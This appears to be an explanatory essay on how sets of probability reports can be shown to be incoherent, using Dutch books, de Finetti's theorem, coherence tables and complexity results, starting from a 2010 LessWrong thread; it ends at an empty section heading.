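# How questions can show that someone who reports probabilities is not a Bayesian or not a rationalist

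## The question and what its words mean

A Bayesian is someone who represents degrees of belief as probabilities between 0 and 1, keeps those probabilities consistent with one another, and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. The name comes from Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English minister whose theorem the rule is based on. "Rationalist" is a looser word, with several competing meanings, for someone who tries to hold accurate, well-supported beliefs and reasons accordingly. Both words describe how a person thinks, which others can usually learn only from what the person says.

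In March 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, proposed a game in the site's *Open Thread* (2010), a page for discussing topics that had no post of their own. The commenter imagined a person who answers every yes/no question by assigning one probability to "yes" and another to "no", and asked for the smallest sequence of questions that lets you decide "for sure" that this person is not a rationalist, or not a Bayesian. The respondent is the person answering, though a computer program could play the part equally well. The examiner picks the questions and judges the answers. A report is any probability the respondent states.

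### How readers answered

The same comment included another puzzle, about what probability a Bayesian should give when they know nothing. On the planet Progsta, a creature called a Sillpruk asks you whether the team Strigli will win the game of Doldun. Several readers gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, because nothing favours either answer. Others went lower because Doldun might have many teams and one winner, the match might end in a tie, or Strigli might not be playing. A commenter called Alicorn argued that false claims vastly outnumber true ones. Someone sitting on a blue couch is not on a red couch, beneath the Great Barrier Reef, or in any of the countless other places one might name, so the answer to most questions about where that person is would be "no". Another reader objected that every false claim has a true negation, which makes the two kinds equally numerous, but granted that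 the answer to a question without a "not" in it is probably more often "no". Somebody then tested the rule by asking, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, whether all salamanders are amphibians. The reply gave this true claim a probability of around 25%.

The people in that exchange were readers of a site devoted to Bayesian reasoning, yet they gave different probabilities for the same question, and none of them caught another in a contradiction. The laws of probability don't determine which of their numbers is right. Some readers also pointed out that a stranger's choice of question is itself evidence. An examiner who hears 0.5 or 0.05 for Strigli has therefore learned very little about whether the respondent is a Bayesian.

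The game drew fewer replies. One reader thought you could never be certain that someone *was* a rationalist or a Bayesian without seeing their source code, because your questions might all miss a single irrational belief. That is right, but the aim of the game is to show that someone is not one, and a hidden flaw only prevents you from confirming that someone is. The same reader expected that ten questions would be enough in practice to sort the great majority of honest people into or out of the "aspiring rationalist" and "Bayesian" clusters.

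Another suggestion was to describe a disease, how common it is and how often a test for it errs, then ask a single question and see whether the respondent works out the right answer. Somebody else proposed asking whether the Bible is literally true, which might expose many irrational people, but added that strictly speaking "it can't be done". They reasoned that 0 and 1 are not really probabilities, so an examiner can never be certain of anything, including a verdict.

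The original commenter came back with a worry of a more logical kind. Suppose the respondent says yes to A, yes to "A implies B", and no to B. Is that enough? Or must the examiner first ask whether the respondent accepts modus ponens, the rule that takes you from A and "A implies B" to B? If the answer is yes, must the examiner then ask whether accepting the rule commits one to B in this case? The questions never run out, and a respondent could defend any set of beliefs at all by rejecting the rule at some suitably high level. One reader cut this short by saying that accepting modus ponens is part of what "rational" means, at least practically, and that there are not many tortoises among the general public. (In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise grants Achilles his premises and keeps declining to draw the conclusion.)

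The regress is much less of a problem for the word "Bayesian". Whether a set of probabilities are consistent with each other is a fact about the numbers, so we can check it without asking whether the person who reported them accepts the rules of probability, just as an auditor can check a total without asking what the bookkeeper believes about addition.

### What a Bayesian's numbers must do

According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, another LessWrong post, subjective Bayesians take a probability to be a degree of uncertainty in somebody's mind. If the respondent reports 0.4 for "Strigli will win" and 0.6 for "Strigli will not win", those numbers describe the respondent's uncertainty, not the match itself.

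The laws that such numbers must obey are usually those of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. They now have "the status of orthodoxy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Under these laws, no probability is below 0, and a claim that must be true has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

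A set of reports is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. We can check this by listing the outcomes, which are the possible combinations of answers to the questions, and looking for probabilities for them that match every report. If the questions are whether Strigli will win, whether it will rain straight after the match, and whether both will happen, there are four outcomes: win and rain, win only, rain only, and neither. The table checks three sets of reports, each in the order win, rain, both.

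| Outcome | Reports 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | Reports 0.4, 0.5, 0.45 | Reports 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win and rain | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Win, no rain | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| No win, rain | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| No win, no rain | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The reports 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 are coherent. If the last were 0.45, they would be incoherent, because a win without rain would need a probability of −0.05 and no distribution allows a negative probability.

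The last column is relevant to the original commenter's later claim that one should "definitely not" give these three events equal probabilities. Coherence does not rule out equal probabilities. A respondent who says 0.5 three times is committed to the view that Strigli wins exactly when it rains, which is a strange belief but breaks no law of probability. One person who replied came close to conceding this, saying that the three numbers could be almost equal for someone convinced that each event implied the other.

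*Conditional probability* is the probability of one claim supposing that another is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the supposed claim, provided that the latter is above 0. With the reports of 0.5 for rain and 0.3 for both rain and a Strigli win, the probability of a Strigli win given rain is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

*Conditionalisation* is the rule that, after learning exactly E, your new probability for H should equal your old probability for H given E. The respondent who began at 0.4 for a Strigli win, and now learns only that it rained, should move to 0.6. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his blog posts on Bayesianism, calls this the standard dynamic norm of Bayesianism but says it is clearly inadequate for self-locating claims, which concern who, where or when one is. For example, someone who is certain at noon that it is now noon has to drop that certainty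 a minute later, but conditionalising never lowers a probability of 1. An examiner can mostly avoid the problem by putting dates and places into the questions.

It is often easier to say how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than the other way about, and *Bayes' rule* converts the one into the other:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The disease question from the thread is a natural place to try it. Let H be "this person has the disease" and E be "the test came back positive". Suppose that 30% of people have the disease, so P(H) = 0.3. The test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it, so P(E given H) = 0.8, and for 20% of those who do not, so P(E given not H) = 0.2. A positive result can arise in two ways, and their probabilities add:

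P(E) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38

P(H given E) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

In a group of 1,000 people, 240 sick people and 140 healthy people would test positive, so about 63% of those who test positive (240 out of 380) are sick. The 0.3 is the *prior*, the probability before the evidence, and the 0.63 is the *posterior*, the probability after it. The question is a flawed test of whether someone is a Bayesian because the examiner supplies all the numbers, so a student who has memorised the formula will pass without applying it to their own beliefs.

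A respondent's reports are *calibrated* if, among the claims that received probability x, a share x are true. Someone who gives 0.8 to each of twenty claims is calibrated on them if sixteen are true. A single claim given 0.8 can't show whether the respondent is calibrated, because the share of true claims can then only be 0 or 1.

### Four standards a respondent can fail

In this report, a "Bayesian" is a respondent whose probabilities are coherent at each time and change by conditionalisation. People who call someone irrational often mean instead that the person's beliefs disagree with the facts or that the person started from unreasonable beliefs. The question about the Bible tests for irrationality in this other sense. A report of 0.99 for the Bible's literal truth does not by itself violate any law of probability, though it may suggest something about how the respondent weighs evidence.

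A respondent can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a respondent might take an ordinary coin from a shop till and, for no reason, give probability 0.99 to its having two heads and 0.01 to its being fair. The respondent then gives the first toss a probability of 0.995 of landing heads, which is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5. The coin lands heads. By Bayes' rule the probability of two heads should rise from 0.99 to about 0.995, and the respondent reports 0.995. These reports are coherent and the update is correct, but the starting belief was absurd. An examiner could show this by asking about the first toss of each of a hundred such coins before any of them lands. The respondent would say 0.995 every time, and about fifty coins would come up heads. A neighbour who reports 0.5 for heads and 0.52 for tails on the same toss is incoherent, because the probabilities of two incompatible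 results cannot add up to more than 1, but is much closer to the truth.

Reasonable starting beliefs are the hardest of the four to define. One reply in the *Open Thread* pointed to *Bead Jar Guesses*, an earlier LessWrong puzzle in which Omega, a stock character in the site's thought experiments, draws a red bead from a jar you know nothing about. Should you now think it more likely that the next bead is red? If you began by treating every possible share of red beads as equally likely, your probability for red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If you began certain that half the beads in an enormous jar were red, it stays at 1/2. Both answers follow from conditionalisation and differ only because the priors differ. Some readers of the thread wanted a rule for the prior as well, and one proposed giving each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −*n*, where *n* is the length of the hypothesis written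 as a program in some fixed binary language. A hypothesis ten digits long would get 1/1,024. The same reader admitted that nobody can measure such lengths with much precision, and relied on later evidence to correct a prior that was not too ridiculous.

That reliance matters because each update starts from earlier beliefs. In *What is Bayesianism?*, posted on LessWrong a few days before the thread opened, Kaj Sotala wrote that today's beliefs depend on yesterday's, and those on last year's, all the way back to assumptions present in the brain before birth. A bad starting assumption can therefore survive many correct updates. Sotala also called Bayesianism an ideal to aim for. Probably no person meets the strict definition across everything they believe, so the examiner has to find a place where the failure shows.

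### Two kinds of refutation, and what a report is evidence of

Some answers rule a respondent out completely. No coherent respondent could report, at the same moment, 0.4 for a Strigli win, 0.5 for rain and 0.45 for both, so these reports are a *certain refutation*. An examiner can't be certain that the respondent gave those three numbers, because the examiner may have misheard. But if the respondent did give them, and meant them, no further fact about the world could make them coherent. The reader who said the game "can't be done" confused certainty about what the respondent said with certainty that those answers are incoherent.

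Other answers are evidence against the respondent but not proof. Suppose the respondent gives 0.9 to each of three claims, regards the three as unrelated, and all three prove false. By the respondent's own numbers, the chance of that was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A *statistical refutation* is a set of answers that a respondent of the kind in question would give only rarely. The examiner decides how rare is rare enough, and an examiner who puts the same three questions to several thousand well-calibrated people should expect to wrongly reject a few of them. The ten questions meant to sort people into clusters could provide at most a statistical refutation, since the reader who proposed them expected only to get most cases right.

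Both kinds of refutation apply first to reports, which may differ from the beliefs behind them. Suppose a respondent believes that each of three teams has exactly one chance in three of winning a match that one of them must win. The respondent may say "0.33" for each team, and these reports are incoherent because they add up to 0.99, even though the belief is coherent. People also misread questions, and they lie. The reader who spoke of ten questions specified an honest answerer. Another reader, discussing the Progsta example, thought the most rational response to the Sillpruk was to ask whether the planet had a custom of killing people who gave the wrong answer. A respondent worried about that may well report something other than what they believe.

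## The fewest questions that expose a contradiction

Suppose the respondent holds all their answers at once and can revise any answer before submitting them. Answers given at different times raise further problems because people change their minds. The examiner needs a set of questions, preferably a small one, whose answers no probability distribution could produce.

The traditional way to show such a contradiction is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the respondent's own prices that loses them money whatever happens. A respondent who reports 0.7 for A is in effect calling $0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so they should be as willing to buy the ticket as to sell it at that price.

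### One, two, three and four questions

In the game from the *Open Thread*, the respondent gives one number to "yes" and another to "no", so a single question can expose a contradiction. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.5, the examiner sells the respondent a ticket on each for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the respondent loses $0.10. If the two numbers added up to 0.9, the examiner would buy both tickets instead.

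This fails if the question might have no right answer. If the Sillpruk never cheated at Doldun, neither "yes" nor "no" is a right answer to "Has the Sillpruk stopped cheating at Doldun?" A respondent who gives 0.5 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" may therefore be keeping 0.2 for "neither". A total above 1 is still incoherent, because "yes" and "no" cannot both be right. The examiner can avoid the problem by announcing that "no" counts as right whenever "yes" is not.

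A respondent whose two numbers always add up to 1 can still fail on one question if the claim is an obvious tautology, such as "it will either rain here tomorrow or not", because any report below 1 is incoherent. The tautology should be obvious because nearly everybody would fail on a difficult one, so it would not help the examiner tell people apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses someone who has no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth, and for whom 0.5 seems more reasonable than full confidence. On a strict reading of the laws of probability, that person is incoherent, and so is anyone who gives 0.5 to the claim that some twenty-digit number is prime.

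A single question cannot expose a contradiction if the claim is *contingent*, meaning it could be true or false, and the two numbers add up to 1, because every report from 0 to 1 is then coherent.

Reports on two claims can contradict each other only if logic rules out some combination of answers. All four combinations of a Strigli win and rain are possible, so any two reports about them are coherent, because the respondent could regard the two as independent. The examiner therefore needs logically connected claims, like the ones in the table. From here on, each report is the probability of "yes", and "no" gets the remainder.

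| Claims asked about | What coherence requires | Reports that fail | The examiner's bets | Respondent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious tautology | The report is 1 | 0.9 | Buy the ticket for $0.90 | $0.10 |
| A; not A | The two add up to 1 | 0.7; 0.4 | Sell both tickets for $1.10 | $0.10 |
| A; A and B | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | 0.4; 0.45 | Sell "A and B" for $0.45, buy A for $0.40 | At least $0.05 |
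| A; B; A or B (where A and B exclude each other) | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | 0.3; 0.3; 0.7 | Sell "A or B" for $0.70, buy A and B for $0.60 | $0.10 |
| A; A implies B; B | P(A) + P(A implies B) ≤ 1 + P(B) | 0.9; 0.9; 0.1 | Sell the first two for $1.80, buy B for $0.10 | At least $0.70 |
| A; B; both; either | P(A) + P(B) = P(both) + P(either) | 0.7; 0.6; 0.4; 0.8 | Sell A and B for $1.30, buy the other two for $1.20 | $0.10 |

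In the third row, the respondent pays $0.45 and receives $0.40, so they start $0.05 down. If A and B are both true, they collect $1 on one ticket and pay out $1 on the other. If A is true and B is false, they only pay out. If A is false, no more money changes hands. They therefore lose at least $0.05 in every case. The earlier example about Strigli and the rain used the same two numbers, so its third report, for rain, was not needed for the contradiction.

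The fifth row gives numbers for the original commenter's modus ponens example. Here "A implies B" means only that A is false or B is true. If the respondent took the second question to be about the probability of B supposing A, the reports would still be inconsistent, since P(B) would have to be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) repeats a milder version used by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which A has probability 0.8, B has 0.3 and "A implies B" has 0.6. These are inconsistent because the probabilities of A and "A implies B" can add up to at most 1 + P(B), which is 1.3, and 0.8 + 0.6 is 1.4.

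In the last row, any three of the four reports are coherent, so the examiner needs all four. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) gives the exact condition. Provided that "both" gets no higher a probability than A or B, and "either" gets no lower, a Dutch book on the four tickets exists exactly when the probabilities for A and B have a different sum from those for "both" and "either".

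### Why every contradiction comes with a losing bet

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that a set of reports is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. Every incoherent set of reports therefore has a Dutch book against it, including those not in the table. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) describes the theorem in its original setting, where a bookmaker posts prices on events and avoids a sure loss if and only if the prices obey the laws of probability. De Finetti called prices "coherent" if they allow no sure loss, and his theorem shows that this definition is equivalent to the one in terms of distributions.

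For one half of the proof, suppose that some probability distribution produces all the reports. Under that distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout, so any combination of tickets has an average gain of zero. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average gain, so no such combination exists.

The other half is geometrical, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains it well. The questions "will Strigli win?" and "will Strigli win and it rain?" have three possible pairs of answers. With 1 for true and 0 for false, these are (1, 1) if Strigli wins in the rain, (1, 0) if Strigli wins in the dry, and (0, 0) if Strigli doesn't win. A probability distribution gives each outcome a weight, so the pair of reports it produces is a weighted average of these three points. The coherent pairs of reports therefore fill the triangle with these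 points as corners.

The pair (0.4, 0.45) lies just outside the triangle, and the nearest point inside it is (0.425, 0.425). The respondent's first number is 0.025 lower than that point's, and the second is 0.025 higher. These differences give the sizes of the losing bets. The examiner buys 0.025 of a ticket on the first claim, where the respondent's price is too low, and sells 0.025 of a ticket on the second, where it is too high. Multiplying both amounts by forty gives the bets in the table. The method works for any number of questions, because a flat boundary through the nearest point always separates the respondent's reports from all the possible outcomes.

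A Dutch book proves that the respondent's reports don't fit any probability distribution, even if nobody places the bets. There are serious objections to the further argument that people *ought* to be coherent because they would otherwise lose money, but these matter much less to the examiner, who only wants to know whether the reports fit a distribution. One objection is that the respondent could decline to bet, or never meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. Another is the philosopher Alan Hájek's "Czech Book" objection, described in the Stanford article, that incoherent prices allow guaranteed profits as well as guaranteed losses, because whoever takes the other side of each bet has a sure gain.

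### Checking the answers with a table of outcomes

For longer forms, the examiner needs a method that does not depend on spotting the right inequality. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Each gene is present in 60% of patients. Suppose the respondent accepts the doctor's hypothesis and reports 0.6 for each gene in a particular patient. Four combinations of genes are possible, and each needs a probability.

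| Genes present | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | b |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | c |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | d |
| Required total | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each column gives an equation:

a + b + d = 0.6

a + c + d = 0.6

b + c + d = 0.6

a + b + c + d = 1

Adding the first three equations gives 2(a + b + c) + 3d = 1.8, and doubling the last gives 2(a + b + c) + 2d = 2. Subtracting gives d = −0.2, but no weight can be negative, so the reports are incoherent. The same totals show which bets lose the respondent money. The examiner buys a ticket on each gene from the respondent for $1.80 altogether, and at least two of the three tickets must pay.

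Finding non-negative numbers that satisfy a list of equations like these is a *linear programming* problem, which computers solve routinely. *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, by Lad, Dickey and Rahman, recasts de Finetti's theory in this form.

The same technique can find the best bets for the examiner. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. An examiner who may stake $1 in total gets the largest guaranteed profit, about $0.011, by putting a third of it on each claim, buying the first two and selling the last.

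Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest profit an examiner can guarantee per dollar staked always equals the smallest adjustment that would make the reports coherent, measured by the largest change to any one report. In this example, raising the model's first two reports by 0.011 and lowering the last by the same amount makes them coherent (0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, allowing for rounding), and no smaller adjustment would.

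### The respondent who always says 50%

Some people answer 50% whenever they feel that they don't know. One question is enough to refute someone who does this every time, if they say 50% even about an obvious tautology. Suppose, then, that the examiner asks only about contingent claims.

Two questions are never enough to expose a contradiction in the reports of someone who gives every contingent claim a probability of 50%. If two contingent claims could both be true and could also both be false, we can assign probability one half to each of those possibilities, which gives each claim a probability of 0.5. If one of those possibilities is ruled out, then each claim must be able to be true without the other, and we can assign one half to each of those cases instead. Either way, some probability distribution produces the reports. This holds even for a claim and its negation, where many people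 would expect to find a contradiction.

Three mutually exclusive claims are enough to expose a contradiction. Suppose the respondent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of "Strigli wins", "the other team wins" and "the match is a tie". The examiner sells the respondent three tickets, each paying $1 if its claim is true, for a total of $1.50. At most one ticket pays, so the respondent loses at least $0.50.

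The choice of questions matters as much as the number. The same respondent's three answers about a win, about rain and about both were coherent, if odd. Asking about two exclusive claims, A and B, and then about "A or B" would also expose a contradiction, but this is really the same test, since A, B and "neither" exclude one another. Going through the possible combinations of three true or false claims shows that three contingent questions can refute a 50% respondent only if the claims exclude one another, perhaps after you replace some of them by their negations.

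This is a problem for a well-known attempt to expose a contradiction with three questions. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was answering people who hold that nobody can give meaningful probabilities to unprecedented events and that the chance of a total nuclear war in the next century is therefore 50/50. He suggested asking them for the probability of a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, of one in the 100 years after that, and of at least one in the whole 200 years. They would have to say 50% each time, and Wiblin thought that this led to a contradiction.

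A respondent can coherently assign a probability of 0.5 to a war in the first century, to a war in the second, and to at least one war in the two centuries together. These answers fit together if the respondent thinks there will be a war in both centuries or in neither, with a probability of 0.5 for each. They commit the respondent to the very strange view that a peaceful first century guarantees a peaceful second one, but that view isn't contradictory.

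Wiblin's argument works if we add a premise. If the respondent grants that the two centuries are independent, the probability of at least one war must be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, not 0.5. It is also enough if they grant any chance of a war in the second century after peace in the first. The examiner needs no premise if the second question is changed to "will there be a total nuclear war in the second century but none in the first?" The first two claims then exclude each other, and the third is true exactly when one of them is, so its probability must be the sum of theirs. A respondent who answers 0.5 to all three questions contradicts this, since the third answer would have to be 1.

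### How large the smallest contradiction can be

Some contradictions take more questions to expose than the examples so far. Suppose a tournament has nine teams and exactly one winner, and a respondent gives each team a probability of 0.1. The nine reports add up to 0.9, so they are incoherent, and the examiner can buy all nine tickets for $0.90 and collect $1. But any eight of the reports are coherent, because they add up to 0.8 and the ninth team could have the remaining 0.2, so the examiner has to ask about all nine teams.

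The same thing happens with *n* teams if the respondent gives each of them a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The total is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is less than 1, but any *n* − 1 of the reports are coherent because the missing team could have the remaining 2/(*n* + 1). So no fixed number of questions about single teams is enough to expose every contradiction, because a tournament can always have more teams than that.

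It helps if the examiner may also ask about groups of teams. The laws of probability require that a claim that is certain to be true gets probability 1, and that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims add up to the probability that one or the other is true. If a respondent has an answer to every question about who wins, including questions about groups, and those answers are incoherent, then at most three of them are needed to show that one of these laws is broken. An examiner who knew which questions to ask would therefore never need more than three.

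An examiner who guesses the pattern in the answers can find incoherent reports quickly. Suppose the respondent gives 0.5 to "one of the first five teams will win", which fits 0.1 for each team. The examiner then asks about the first seven teams, and the answer is 0.75, which does not fit. The respondent gives 0.6 to the first six and 0.1 to the seventh team alone. These last three reports are incoherent, since 0.6 and 0.1 add up to 0.7 rather than 0.75, and it took four questions to find them. By cutting the range in half each time, an examiner could do the same for a thousand teams with about ten questions about groups and one about a single team, as long as the respondent gives every team the same probability when asked about it alone.

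If the examiner has to work with a fixed form, a theorem about geometry gives a limit. We can draw every distribution over the three outcomes of Strigli's match (win, lose or tie) as a point in a triangle, with certainty of one outcome at each corner. The distributions that agree with a report of 0.25 for a win form a line across the triangle. Reports of 0.25 for a loss and 0.25 for a tie give two more lines. Each pair of lines crosses inside the triangle, so each pair of reports is coherent. But the three lines have no point in common, so no distribution agrees with all three reports.

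With *m* outcomes, the triangle becomes a shape with *m* − 1 dimensions, and each report cuts a flat slice through it (Mundici 2021, *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*). These slices are *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a slice stays inside it. Eduard Helly proved that if you have finitely many convex sets in *d* dimensions, and every *d* + 1 of them share a point, then they all share a point. Here *d* + 1 is *m*, so if a whole form is incoherent, some set of at most *m* of its answers is incoherent by itself.

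This limit can't be lowered in general, because the tournament has nine outcomes and it takes nine answers to expose the contradiction. The limit helps only when a form has more questions than outcomes. Ten unrelated yes/no questions can have 1,024 outcomes, and a limit of 1,024 answers is no help when there are only ten. The limit does help with forms like the one Andrews and Sarkar used, which divided a stock's return into four ranges and asked about every possible grouping of them. That form has fourteen questions but only four outcomes, so by Helly's theorem any contradiction must appear in some four or fewer of the answers. Because the form includes every grouping, the argument about groups of teams lowers this to three.

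### Why a pass proves so little

If a respondent's answers have been coherent so far, the next question always has a coherent answer. De Finetti showed this in what he called the fundamental theorem of probability, which *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) restates. Coherent reports either fix the probability of a further claim or leave a closed interval of values for it, any of which is coherent.

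Suppose the respondent has reported 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, and the examiner now asks for the probability *x* that both are true. Since the probabilities of the four possible cases must add up to 1, A without B must have probability 0.7 − *x*, B without A must have 0.6 − *x*, and the case where both are false must have *x* − 0.3. None of these can be negative, so *x* must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Mundici explains why the possible values always form a range without gaps. The distributions that match the earlier reports form a single connected set, so the probability of the new claim takes every value between its lowest and its highest.

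The narrower the interval, the harder it is to give a consistent answer by guessing. Someone who picked *x* at random between 0 and 1 would land in the permitted range three times in ten. If the respondent answers 0.5, the interval for "A or B" shrinks to a single point, 0.8, and a guess would almost certainly fail. A question about an unrelated claim permits any answer from 0 to 1, so it cannot expose a contradiction. An examiner who can ask only a few questions should therefore choose those whose answers are nearly determined by the earlier ones.

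The theorem also holds for questions of the form "how likely is A, supposing B?" According to *Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020), if the answers to a list of these questions are coherent, there is a closed interval of answers to the next question that keep them coherent. So the examiner can't force a contradiction by asking questions with suppositions.

No finite number of coherent answers shows that a respondent is coherent in general. The respondent may contradict an earlier answer on the next question, or may have no opinions at all. For example, a program could use linear programming to find the interval of probabilities consistent with its earlier answers, then report the midpoint. Its answers would never contradict each other, but they would depend on the order of the questions and on nothing about the world. De Finetti's theorem allows any value in the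 interval, and he gave no specific rule for choosing one.

### When the check itself takes too long

The program would become impractical for long forms, because each new unrelated claim doubles the number of outcomes. A form with fifty such claims would need a table with more than a quadrillion rows. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether a list of reports is coherent *probabilistic satisfiability*, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that it is *NP-complete*. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and that such a method would also give fast solutions to many other famously hard problems.

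Their proof turns on a puzzle about colours. Take a map and suppose that somebody has coloured each region red, green or blue. The respondent gives 1/3 to each colour for each region, and is certain that no region has two colours and that no two neighbours share one. Are these reports coherent? If they are, then the three colours of each region use up the whole probability, so in any outcome with a positive weight every region has exactly one colour and differs from its neighbours. Such an outcome is a legal colouring of the map. In the other direction, if there is a legal colouring, you can rotate the colours to get two more, give each of the three a weight of 1/3, and recover all the reports. So the respondent is coherent exactly when three colours are enough for the map, and deciding that is already NP-complete. (The proof itself uses networks of points and links, which include maps as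 a special case.)

Sometimes the contradiction is easy to see. If four regions all touch one another, at most one of them can be red, yet the respondent's four probabilities for red add up to 4/3. On a large map, the contradiction may involve many regions at once and go unnoticed. Each statement in the puzzle connects at most two simple claims, so a computer could check the list quickly if the respondent were certain of every answer. The intermediate probabilities make the problem hard.

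It can also be harder to check a proof that reports are incoherent than a proof that they are coherent. As Finger explains, if *k* reports are coherent, some distribution that gives positive weight to at most *k* + 1 outcomes produces them. A respondent with a hundred coherent answers could therefore list at most 101 outcomes and their weights, and anybody could check the answers by addition. An examiner can demonstrate incoherence with a set of losing bets, but confirming that the bets always lose requires finding the respondent's best outcome. Georgakopoulos and colleagues point out that this kind of search is itself NP-complete.

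An honest respondent may hand in an incoherent form because nobody, including the examiner, could have found the mistake in a reasonable time. But someone who gives "A and B" a higher probability than A could easily have found the mistake. Between these extremes, the examiner can partly control how hard mistakes are to find. If each question connects at most two basic claims, and the connections never form a loop, a computer can check the whole form in a time that grows only moderately with its length.

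## Questions asked one after another

In conversation, an examiner gets the answers one at a time, and the respondent can change their mind between answers. Sometimes they should, because a question can be evidence about its own answer or about the answers to earlier questions. For example, if a passer-by asks whether you meant to leave your headlights on, you will think it more likely that they are on, because few people would ask otherwise. A respondent who reasons well may therefore give a series of reports that fits no single probability distribution.

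### When a question changes the answer

One reader of the *Open Thread* made this point in reply to the claim that nobody should give equal probabilities to a Strigli win, to rain after the match and to both together. If the examiner asks about them in that order, the reader might answer 50% to each of the first two questions and 50% again to the third, because being asked the third question made the win and the rain seem more likely than before.

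Given in sequence, these reports don't commit the respondent to thinking that Strigli wins exactly when it rains, as they would if given all at once. The respondent could have started out treating the two events as unrelated. Say the respondent begins with 0.25 on each of the four outcomes, and suspects that the examiner has seen the weather forecast and the team sheet. The respondent thinks such an examiner is three times as likely to ask about both events if both are going to happen. By Bayes' rule, the third question raises the probability of both to

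(3 × 0.25) / (3 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5

The probability of a win has meanwhile gone up to about 0.67, but the examiner hasn't asked about it again.

Now suppose that the reports are 0.5, 0.5 and then 0.6, which contradict one another if the respondent holds all three at once. The same respondent could reach 0.6 coherently by treating the third question as evidence, but would have to think the examiner 4.5 times as likely to ask it if both events were coming than if they were not. The other three outcomes would then share the remaining 0.4 equally, so the probability of a win would be 0.6 + 0.133, or about 0.73, and the probability of rain would be the same. These figures depend on the respondent's starting beliefs, but any coherent respondent who gives 0.6 to both events together must by then give at least 0.6 to each. The examiner can check this by asking about each event again. Answers of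 0.73 would be consistent with the 0.6, but an answer of 0.5 for a win would contradict it if the respondent still stands by the 0.6.

The respondent has to confirm the 0.6 because the repeated question might also be evidence. The same excuse can explain any answers strictly between 0 and 1 to any list of contingent questions. Some Bayesian would give exactly those answers in that order, because a suitable belief about the examiner's habits would make each new question move the probabilities by the right amount. A sequence can still provide a certain refutation if the respondent assigns an obvious tautology a probability below 1, or assigns a claim probability 1 and later lowers it, since conditionalising never lowers a probability of 1. Most other clashes become certain refutations only once the respondent affirms the answers together.

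The excuse can be very implausible, though. A respondent whose probability for "both" rose from 0.25 to 0.99 on hearing the question would have to think the examiner was 297 times as likely to ask it when both events were going to happen as when at least one wasn't. If the questions are about coins that nobody has tossed yet, the examiner can't know more about the outcomes than the respondent does, so the choice of question shouldn't change the respondent's probabilities.

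### Why this question and not another

A respondent who knows nothing about a claim can still think about why the examiner chose it. If the examiner was equally likely to ask a question or its negation, the probability of "yes" is 0.5. The equal number of true and false claims, which one reader of the *Open Thread* pointed out, doesn't by itself justify 0.5, because people don't pick questions at random from all possible claims. They are more likely to ask whether the prime minister will resign within six months than whether the prime minister will fail to resign.

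Questions about public events are usually about whether something will change, and over a few months most things don't. By early 2020, about 29% of the yes/no questions on Metaculus, a website where members forecast such events, had resolved "yes". Someone who knew only that a question came from Metaculus could reasonably have started at a probability of 0.29, or 0.71 if the question was negated. But the share depends on who writes the questions and when. Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's founders, made a rough count in July 2020 and found that 54% had resolved "yes" since the start of March, when the Covid pandemic was changing many things quickly.

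An examiner therefore shouldn't mark down a respondent for giving an unfamiliar claim a probability of either 0.5 or 0.29. It would be a mistake to apply 0.29 as a fixed rule, because the respondent would then give 0.29 to both a claim and its negation, and holding both answers at once is incoherent.

### What order does to people's answers

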